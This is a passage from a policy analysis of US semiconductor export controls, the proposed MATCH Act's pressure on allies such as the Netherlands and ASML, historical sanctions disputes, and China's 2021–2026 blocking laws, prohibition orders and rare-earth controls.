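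Comparing China's progress with its earlier plans is one way to estimate what would have happened without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says the Made in China 2025 programme set two targets to meet before 2025: 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm chips would be Chinese, and China would have a domestic immersion DUV machine. Bernstein's 16% for 2024 covers all equipment, including simpler tools that local firms find easier to make, so China probably missed the first target by a wide margin.

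The immersion machine was also late. SMIC has been running one since September 2025, and a state-backed company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year, and nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce (2026).

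So even if the controls stimulated China's chip industry, they did not put China ahead of the schedule it had set before they began. Official targets are often optimistic, though, and China might have missed these by more without the controls. CSIS also points to solar panels and electric cars, industries in which China pursued self-sufficiency without foreign export controls. The comparison suggests that much of the chip drive would have happened anyway. It is imperfect because a Chinese carmaker could sell to ordinary drivers from the start, while a new maker of chipmaking tools has to persuade a few very cautious fabs.

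Both arguments can be right, because the delay came first and any stimulus would take longer to appear. On chips, the evidence up to 2026 favors the supporters. Huawei went from being among the leaders to several years behind, and it is short of AI chips even after receiving millions of dies that the controls should have blocked. On tools, the critics are probably right that the controls brought local toolmakers customers sooner, though no one has shown how much sooner. A drafter who needs only a few years' delay can accept helping those toolmakers more easily than one who wants a permanent lead.

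Sales records for each fab and type of tool would help measure how much the controls stimulated demand for local tools. An analyst could compare restricted fabs with similar Chinese fabs that could still buy foreign equipment. If the local share of purchases rose from 10% to 35% at the restricted fabs and from 10% to 22% at the others, the controls would account for about 13 points of the 25-point rise. That estimate would be too low if the unrestricted fabs were buying local tools because they feared being restricted next. The analyst would also need figures from before 2018 to check whether the local share was already rising. The toolmakers hold much of the necessary data, and the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained some of it for *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

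To measure the delay, analysts need SMIC's advanced wafer output and yields, and they need to exclude TSMC's dies from Huawei's totals. Regular teardowns would show when the stockpile runs out. If Ascend shipments keep growing after that with Chinese dies and memory, the supporters can no longer attribute the growth to Sophgo, although imported DUV machines will still account for part of it.

The MATCH Act would be a clearer test, because it would stop sales of the immersion machines that Chinese fabs can still buy. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted by CNA, expects forcing ASML's engineers out of China to give domestic efforts "a huge shot in the arm". If he is right, fabs should begin using local immersion machines for commercial production well before the end of UBS's two-to-five-year range. Deliveries would be a poor measure of this, because Triolo also warns that a machine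 can reach a fab long before it can run there day and night for a year.

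## Bringing allies along: exemptions, deadlines and compulsion

The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, is an American ally. Washington has sometimes ordered allied companies to comply with its restrictions and sometimes exempted countries that adopt similar controls of their own. The MATCH Act would add a deadline. Allies usually share some of Washington's aims, so they should be easier to persuade than neutral states. But Washington also needs their help with other things, and a quarrel with them can do it more harm.

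### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. His main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European firms were supplying much of its equipment, including turbines that used General Electric's technology. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made such equipment under American licences. The extension to foreign licensees was a forerunner of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

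European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies to comply with the American controls. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built. The Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American supplies and then penalised firms in Britain, Italy and West Germany, but it soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas goods. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, less than five months after extending them.

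The compliance inequality explains why the European firms defied Washington. Their governments were giving them direct orders, so q, the chance of punishment at home for obeying Washington, was close to one. L, the loss from defying Washington, was painful but limited, because a company cut off from American oil and gas technology could still keep its bank accounts.

Reagan presented lifting the controls as part of an agreement with the allies to study tighter rules on strategic trade and credit. France denied being a party to the agreement, so it is unclear whether Washington got anything in return. The pipeline was delivering gas by 1984.

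### The 1996 Cuba and Iran acts

Congress tried again in 1996 with two laws. The Helms-Burton Act lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue foreign companies that use it, and bars those companies' executives from the United States. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, now the Iran Sanctions Act, penalised foreign companies that invested in either country's oil industry.

The EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and passed its blocking law that November. The law applies only to the American laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce American judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the American laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. Each member state sets its own penalties.

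Washington then backed away from enforcement. In May 1998 the Clinton administration waived sanctions on the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners over a $2 billion gas project in Iran. Every six months until 2019, presidents suspended the right to sue over Cuban property, and the United States sanctioned nobody under the Iran act until 2010.

The blocking law probably deserves only part of the credit. The WTO case, which the EU suspended in 1997 during negotiations, could have led to an unwelcome ruling for Washington on how far it could use national security to justify trade restrictions. The EU also promised closer cooperation against weapons proliferation and terrorism. European companies could still invest in Iran, but they depended on the president's willingness to grant waivers.

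### Why European firms left Iran in 2018

That goodwill was gone by May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal. France, Germany and Britain wanted their companies to stay in Iran, and the EU added the restored American sanctions to its blocking law that August. Total still left Iran, where it had spent less than €40 million on its new gas project. The company had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States, and American banks took part in over 90% of its financing.

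Even public bodies would not take the risk. The EU had cleared its lending arm, the European Investment Bank, to finance projects in Iran, but the bank declined because it raised money on American markets. SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnected several Iranian banks that November.

France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to allow trade with Iran without any bank having to send money into or out of the country. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, while a French firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. INSTEX would arrange for the French buyer to pay the German seller, and an Iranian counterpart would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower.

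INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European governments, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. But the design had problems too. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, it bought much less from Iran than it sold there, so there were few payments to match. INSTEX also did nothing to reduce L, because a company that used it could avoid dollars and still lose its American customers, banks and shareholders if Washington objected to the sale.

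### Bank Melli v Telekom Deutschland

In the most important court case on the blocking law, Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, sued Telekom Deutschland for cancelling its phone and internet contracts. Telekom had cancelled them in November 2018, days after Washington put the bank back on the SDN list.

In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice gave Bank Melli a partial victory. It ruled that a European company breaks the blocking law by complying with the listed American sanctions even if no American official has ordered it to. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove it had another reason.

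The court also ruled that national judges should not annul a cancellation if this would cause the company disproportionate losses. They should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply, which Telekom had not. The group that owns Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States. Under this test, a company that depends more on the American market has a better excuse for obeying Washington, so the blocking law is weakest against the companies that American threats influence most.

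The penalties are small as well. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking law is €500,000, which is trivial for a company that could otherwise lose half its business. A drafter in Washington can treat q×B as close to zero for most large European firms unless a government gives them direct orders, as France did in 1982.

The blocking law has occasionally worked in small cases. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers because an American fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings against the bank, which restored the accounts after its new owner obtained permission from the United States, which gave up nothing it considered important by agreeing.

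### Exempting allies with their own controls

An exemption gives an ally control over its own companies' licences, which it usually wants. When BIS extended the FDPR to a wide range of goods going to Russia in February 2022, it exempted the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries that had committed to similar controls, but not South Korea. Korean manufacturers faced having to ask Washington for licences that their Japanese competitors could get at home. Seoul announced its own controls within days, and BIS added it to the exempt list in early March. Russia's invasion was already pushing Seoul towards controls, so the prospect of an exemption may mainly have sped up its decision.

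Chipmaking equipment was harder because the allies had much more to lose. Washington's first success relied on persuasion. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, describes an EUV machine bound for China in Trump's first term that contained too little American content for Washington to block it. American officials instead showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

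In October 2022 BIS restricted American toolmakers' sales to China's advanced fabs but left Dutch and Japanese toolmakers largely free to sell to them. In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose controls too. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July and the Dutch controls on 1 September. Neither government named China in its rules. In January 2024 ASML said that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for machines it was due to ship to China.

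BIS rewarded both countries for having their own controls with an exemption in its December 2024 rules, and the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025. This approach has worked better with governments than compulsion has, but it has been slower, and Chinese fabs used the time to stockpile DUV machines.

The allies' controls also leave a large gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. Servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income, so American companies have reason to complain that they gave up this business while their foreign competitors kept it.

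### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would close these gaps by giving allies a fixed time to match American controls. It gives officials 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and Chinese facilities it covers. The Commerce and State departments must start negotiating with allies immediately. By day 150 they must certify whether each ally has adopted controls with "the same practical effect". They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps towards adopting them.

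Under the bill, if an ally has not matched the controls and diplomacy has failed, Commerce must take jurisdiction over that country's equipment. The department would bar most sales of listed equipment to China and require licences for servicing, which it would normally refuse. The bill covers foreign goods with any American content, or with chips presumed to come from American technology, so it would apply to almost every advanced machine. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, which matters most to South Korea and Taiwan.

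The U.S. House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differs in several ways. It replaced an earlier draft that also gave allies 150 days.

| | Senate bill as introduced | House committee version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | A finding that the ally has not aligned, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security | A list of allies that have not aligned |
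| Servicing | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The two versions have an important difference in their triggers, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. Under the Senate text, an administration that wants to avoid a fight can say that diplomacy is not yet exhausted. It then couldn't make either certification, and the bill has no provision for that case. The House text gives the administration less room to avoid one, because an ally's failure to align is enough to meet the trigger.

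The Senate text also appears to contain a drafting error. Diplomats must ask allies to control "covered" equipment, meaning the items on the American list, but officials can certify an ally as aligned only if it controls "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment" under its jurisdiction. If the text is read literally, an ally could control every item on the list and still not qualify.

Even a willing ally might struggle to meet a 150-day deadline. After the January 2023 agreement, Japan took about 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about 217, so both would have needed the Senate bill's extension. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the extended deadline on 17 August.

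### Why an ally might let the deadline pass

The penalty Washington threatens is much the same as what it is asking for. ASML loses Chinese sales either way, but under American law instead of Dutch law if the Netherlands refuses to align.

Suppose alignment would cost an ally $5 billion in lost sales and another $1 billion in Chinese retaliation. If it refuses, there is a 60% chance that Washington blocks the same $5 billion in sales, but Beijing would then blame Washington and not retaliate against the ally. Refusing therefore costs $3 billion on average, while aligning costs $6 billion. Even if American action were certain, refusing would be $1 billion cheaper. For the ally to align in that case, it would have to value control over its own licences at more than $1 billion, or Washington would have to offer it something. The Senate bill calls for "positive incentives" but leaves officials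 to decide what they should be.

Amuse on X, which opposes the bill, argues that the deadline strengthens one threat while weakening every offer that depends on the president's discretion. For example, the Dutch might offer to immediately stop servicing the most capable machines at a few important fabs in return for keeping case-by-case licences for older ones. Trump might prefer this to a wider ban that took longer to work, but the bill might not let him accept it. The bill's supporters could answer that the Dutch have less reason to offer anything if they think the president will never act.

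### Where the governments stand

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when ministers went to Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

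Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state-media summary of a POLITICO report. Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with important parts. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with Washington. France's trade minister went further, saying the EU would respond if the act harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

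Japan has been much quieter. Its government declined to comment on the bill in April, as the Dutch government did then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, so Japan's silence probably doesn't mean it has little at stake.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The lost revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year, based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, so the loss would be roughly three-quarters of its Chinese business. That seems high for servicing alone, so the estimate may include lost sales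 of new machines.

### The sponsors' case and the bill's progress

The sponsors argue that allied companies are undermining controls that American companies have to obey. Amuse on X cites a congressional investigation which found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. That total includes sales by American firms, so it doesn't show how much allied companies gained at the expense of American ones.

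A second argument concerns Chinese companies that buy machines for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that the bill would cover all the facilities of certain companies. Those companies would therefore gain nothing by moving machines between their fabs. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)).

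The effect would depend heavily on servicing. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese fabs would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk argues that this is less certain, because many of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the fabs. Spare parts would be harder to replace, and nobody knows how many of them Chinese or unauthorised suppliers could provide.

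The sponsors are also asking allies to accept a stricter standard than Washington applies to itself, since it has been approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The bill would affect more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

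By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence act for 2027, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, had given it, according to a report by Maggie Eastland. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American licences to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. ASML's loss would depend on how many licences Washington granted.

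The leaders had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear which deadline they had chosen. Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months, which could mean the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus its 90-day extension.

Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Amuse on X reports that prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December, and that the Dutch would ask the administration not to enforce the act if it passed. Trump's waiver of the Russian oil tariffs in October gave them some reason to hope he would agree.

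### Is it legal?

Under international law, a state generally needs a recognised link to foreign conduct before it can regulate that conduct, for example that it took place partly on the state's territory or that the people involved are its nationals. Many states also accept the effects doctrine, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has direct, substantial and foreseeable effects on its territory. American courts developed the doctrine in cases about foreign cartels, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of it in a 2017 case against Intel. European governments therefore can't object to every law that reaches abroad.

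They do have a good argument about a DUV machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands and sells to a fab in Shanghai. The seller is Dutch and the sale takes place outside American territory. The machine might eventually help China's armed forces, but that would affect the United States much less directly than a cartel that raises prices for American buyers. The European Community made a similar case against the pipeline controls in 1982, adding that goods and technology have no nationality.

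A Dutch court took the same view that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union because of Reagan's controls. The court ordered Sensor to deliver, finding that it was a Dutch company despite its American owner and that the sale had no direct effect in the United States that could justify the controls.

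Washington's reply depends on the tool. If a payment passes through New York, American law applies because part of the transaction takes place on American territory. For secondary sanctions, Washington argues that it only decides who may use its own banks and markets. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in 1986, when it found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But that embargo did not punish other countries for trading with Nicaragua.

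Washington justifies the FDPR on national security grounds and by arguing that foreign companies accept American conditions when they take American technology. The second argument is reasonable if a company signed a contract promising to follow American export rules. It is weaker if Washington wrote the rule after the company bought the technology, or if the company is several steps down the supply chain and never agreed to any conditions.

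A drafter can reduce the legal risk by restricting exports of American parts instead of claiming control over the finished machine. For example, ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for ASML's DUV machines, and Washington has a much stronger claim to control what leaves Cymer's factory in California than what leaves ASML's in the Netherlands. The Senate bill allows Commerce to control the parts, the finished machines, or both.

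No court is likely to settle the question soon. The United States no longer accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. The EU could bring a WTO case, but Washington says that each country decides for itself what its security requires. Washington could also leave the case unresolved by appealing a ruling to the WTO's appeals body, which has had no members since 2020.

### What allied resentment has changed

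Resentment has had little effect on whether large companies comply, as their departure from Iran in 2018 showed. American export rules have even changed an ally's policy. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, but after BIS applied the FDPR to Huawei's chips in May, British security officials concluded that they could no longer rely on the company's supply of parts. In July Britain banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

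Diplomatic cooperation suffered more clearly. In August 2020 Washington asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and Britain, France and Germany abstained. They then rejected Washington's attempt to restore the older UN sanctions, arguing that the United States had left the nuclear deal. The three countries restored those sanctions in 2025, after Iran expanded its nuclear programme. The quarrel delayed their cooperation with Washington on Iran by years, but it did not stop them from coordinating sanctions on Russia with the United States in 2022.

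There is little public evidence that disputes over sanctions or export controls have reduced intelligence sharing. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies, but they cited concerns about politicisation and human rights, not export rules. If MATCH led them to share less about Chinese buyers, BIS would find violations harder to detect, but outsiders might never learn that sharing had declined.

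The EU has also given itself a way to retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict trade, investment and public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change the policy of the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act might count as such pressure, but a weighted majority of member states would have to agree, and some may not want a trade war with the United States over ASML.

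The longer-term risk is that foreign companies stop using American parts, though the satellite industry shows how hard that can be. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, which kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites that it said contained no restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. Thales gave up the product line in 2013 after learning that some parts from an American supplier were restricted. By then Congress had agreed to let the president relax the rules, partly because American manufacturers were losing sales.

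ASML would find it even harder to do without American technology, because replacing a few major parts would not take its machines outside the MATCH Act. It could replace Cymer's light sources in some DUV machines with those that Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, already makes. But to avoid the act, ASML would need a supply chain with no American technology in it. China is working hardest to build one.

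## Preparing for retaliation and blocking laws: China's response

Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly, but a chip industry free of American technology is still years away. Beijing has faster ways to weaken American threats. A blocking law raises q×B, the expected loss to a third party from obeying Washington. Retaliation lowers p, because Washington is less likely to carry out a threat if doing so will seriously harm the United States, and third parties know this.

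Suppose Washington values cutting off a large Chinese bank at $10 billion and expects $4 billion of disruption to its own economy, so it would go ahead. If it also sees a 40% chance that Beijing will respond by withholding goods whose loss would cost Americans $20 billion, the expected cost rises to $12 billion and Washington holds back. A bank that can make the same calculation will estimate its chance of being cut off at close to zero.

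Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to confirming this when he launched Operation Economic Outcast. NPR's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026) reports that he would not say when Iran's biggest trading partners might face secondary sanctions, and asked, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" Jim Mullinax, a former State Department sanctions official quoted in The Maritime Executive's *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon*, thought that China's reaction would depend on the size of the bank but that Washington should expect retaliation either way.

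### The laws of 2021

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued its blocking rules in January 2021. They are aimed particularly at secondary sanctions, covering foreign measures that stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with a third country. MOFCOM can issue a prohibition order that forbids compliance with such a measure, and a Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied can sue for damages.

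The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021 and covers foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. It lets Beijing freeze the assets of those responsible, refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. It also contains a right to sue, which a Chinese offshore-engineering company used in the Nanjing Maritime Court after a foreign customer withheld payment because of American sanctions, and the customer settled.

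For five years Beijing issued no prohibition orders and mostly punished individual foreign companies. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its Unreliable Entity List, which dates from 2020, after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. It still uses this approach. A MOFCOM order reposted by Webull (2026) forbade people and organisations in China to deal with Compliance Testing, a small American testing firm, from 5 August 2026. Such penalties may frighten other companies, but they don't specify which American measures a bank in Shanghai has to ignore.

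### Decrees 834 and 835

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two decrees that rank above MOFCOM's rules. Decree 834, issued on 7 April, concerns supply chains. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains that officials may investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal dealings with Chinese firms, which could include refusing a sale because of foreign export controls. A Japanese toolmaker that cancels a delivery to a Chinese fab because of the FDPR could therefore lose its right to trade with China. Officials can also bar people who violate the resulting countermeasures from leaving China.

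Decree 835, of 13 April, covers foreign laws that are improperly applied outside their own country's territory. The Ministry of Justice leads the effort to identify them. According to Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), it must consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate link with the country regulating it, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organisations. It may also consider anything else it thinks relevant. Anyone can propose a measure for review, so a sanctioned refinery could ask for one. An American penalty for buying Iranian oil in yuan would be an easy case, because the purchase has no link to the United States.

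Once the ministry has identified a measure as improper, nobody may implement it or help others implement it. The ministry doesn't have to announce its finding, so it's unclear how a company would learn of one that wasn't announced. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure. Debevoise counts the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies among them, but a foreign parent apparently can't apply.

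Officials can summon a company that complies with an improper measure and tell it to stop. They can also send it a prohibition order, which under Decree 835 names a particular organisation or person and can bind foreigners as well as Chinese. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the penalties for disobeying include fines, exclusion from government contracts, and restrictions on trade, data transfers and travel.

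The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote an improper measure or help implement it. Beijing can freeze a listed company's assets in China and block its trade and investment. It can extend these penalties to any company the listed one controls. Because the decree covers promotion, lobbying may be enough to get a company listed. If Beijing identified the MATCH Act as an improper measure, an American toolmaker that had urged Congress to pass it could be listed even if it had never refused a Chinese order.

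Any Chinese citizen or organisation harmed by a company's compliance with an improper measure can sue that company, wherever it is based. Officials may prefer to leave an important foreign investor alone, but an injured customer has no such reason for restraint. The company's risk of facing legal action for complying therefore no longer depends only on what Beijing wants.

### The order of 2 May 2026

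MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order on 2 May, eight days after OFAC listed Hengli's Dalian refinery. The order forbids compliance with American sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refineries: Luqing, Jincheng, Shengxing and Xinhai. It covers their SDN listings, the asset freezes and the ban on dealing with them.

MOFCOM used the 2021 rules instead of Decree 835. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) interprets this as restraint, since the older rules apply to Chinese parties while the decree arguably applies abroad. Trump was due in Beijing less than two weeks later. The Ministry of Justice first used Decree 835 against the European Union, on 15 May, forbidding anyone to help with an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment.

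Lawyers disagree about who must obey the May order. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* notes that the order doesn't specify. Debevoise reads it as covering Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China. Zhao Deming, a Chinese lawyer writing in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), reads it as covering any company or person.

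Zhao also distinguishes between deals that sanctions have made impossible and deals that a company could still carry out. Ending a contract that has become impossible does not normally break the order, but refusing business that is still possible does. Zhao calls such refusals "over-obedient", which is close to what American lawyers call overcompliance. On this reading, the order targets the extra caution that makes a vague American threat so effective.

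### A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai

Suppose Hengli asks the Shanghai branch of a London bank to pay a supplier in dollars. The payment would go through the bank's New York branch, which would have to freeze it because Hengli is on the SDN list. On Zhao's reading, the Shanghai branch would probably not break the Chinese order by telling Hengli that the payment is impossible.

Hengli then asks the branch to pay a supplier in Ningbo in yuan. The payment involves no American person or bank, so the branch could make it without breaching primary sanctions. But OFAC could treat it as a significant transaction for a listed refinery and close the bank's dollar accounts. If the branch refuses because of the SDN list, Hengli could sue it.

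The bank could argue that the MOFCOM order doesn't apply to its Shanghai branch, because the branch is legally part of the London bank, not a Chinese company. Debevoise refers to subsidiaries but doesn't mention branches. Neither a Chinese bank nor a foreign bank with a separate Chinese subsidiary could use this argument. An American bank would have even less choice, because its Shanghai branch is a US person and can't make even the yuan payment.

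Some invented figures show how the London bank might decide. It earns $5 million from Hengli, would lose $5 billion if Washington cut it off, and puts the chance of that at 1%, so its expected loss from paying is $50 million. Its Chinese business is worth $1 billion, and it sees a 2% chance of losing that business if it refuses. Its expected loss from refusing is therefore $25 million, including the $5 million from Hengli, so it refuses. If it put the chance of Chinese punishment above 4.5%, it would pay. Beijing could change the bank's decision with one or two well-publicised cases, without making the penalty harsher.

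The bank may be able to avoid a direct choice. A Chinese company can ask MOFCOM for an exemption and should get an answer within 30 days of the ministry accepting the application. But by applying, the company reveals to the Chinese government that it wants to obey American sanctions. It is safer for a bank to refuse a loan for a commercial reason. Losing access to dollars makes a refinery a worse credit risk, and a bank can turn it down on those grounds. Debevoise advises companies to revise contract clauses that explicitly let them cancel because of foreign sanctions, since these could become evidence against them.

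### What banks and traders did

Hengli began losing business before MOFCOM stepped in. At least two of its petrochemical customers in Asia quickly cancelled orders after OFAC listed it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions on China oil giant turn up heat on teapot refiners*. Hengli said it had more than three months' supply of crude and would settle future purchases in yuan. It denied ever trading with Iran.

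Meanwhile, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, China's banking regulator had advised the largest lenders to make no new yuan loans to the five refineries, leave existing loans in place and wait for further guidance. The regulator gave this advice verbally before the holiday that began on 1 May. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, 2026).

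If the report is accurate, China's banking regulator was asking banks to do part of what Washington wanted a day or more before MOFCOM forbade it. MOFCOM's order let Beijing publicly defy Washington just before a summit, while the regulator's loan pause protected the banks with the most to lose. Beijing did something similar when it left Iranian payments to Bank of Kunlun while its largest banks quietly complied with American sanctions.

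The pause in lending to Hengli may not have continued after the order. Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Defy U.S. Sanctions in Escalation Over Iran* reported that Hengli's lenders were asking the regulator what to do. They had a lot of business at stake, because Hengli's parent had planned for 235 billion yuan ($34 billion) of bank credit in 2026 for itself and its subsidiaries. A long pause could have hurt the group more than losing a few foreign customers.

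The episode suggests that q was low for China's largest banks, at least at first, because a bank that follows its own regulator's advice is unlikely to be punished for it. A foreign bank in Shanghai has less protection because it may not have received the same advice, and it would have trouble proving in court that other banks had received a verbal instruction.

The refineries were having trouble receiving crude and had to sell fuel under other names, according to Reuters' *China’s Commerce Ministry blocks US sanctions against five refineries*. These problems began before the order, so they show that the sanctions were hurting the refineries but are little evidence of whether the order helped. The naval blockade also makes it hard to judge the order's effect in later months. In August the United States was still accusing Hengli of being a major importer of Iranian crude, and Hengli still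 denied it, according to Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026).

Washington has not forced the large banks to choose. Neither of the late-November rounds described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) targeted them. Analysts at Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, told Bloomberg in May that Beijing would probably respond more forcefully if Washington sanctioned the refineries' banks or large state-owned companies.

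### How China copied the American export rules

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within two months some foreign car factories had stopped work for lack of magnets, which showed that Beijing could do real damage.

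In late September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adds the listed owners' stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is covered, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). If one of the owners is subject to an FDPR, the affiliate is too, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). A listed Chinese company could no longer escape the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary.

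On 9 October MOFCOM published Announcement 61, its first attempt to control exports of foreign-made goods from one foreign country to another. It had given itself the legal power to do this in 2024, so the announcement was more than a quick answer to BIS. Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025) describes rules that closely follow the American ones:

| | American rule | Announcement 61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
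| Value of controlled content | Above 25% for most destinations | 0.1% or more |
| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | FDPR | Listed rare-earth goods made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology |
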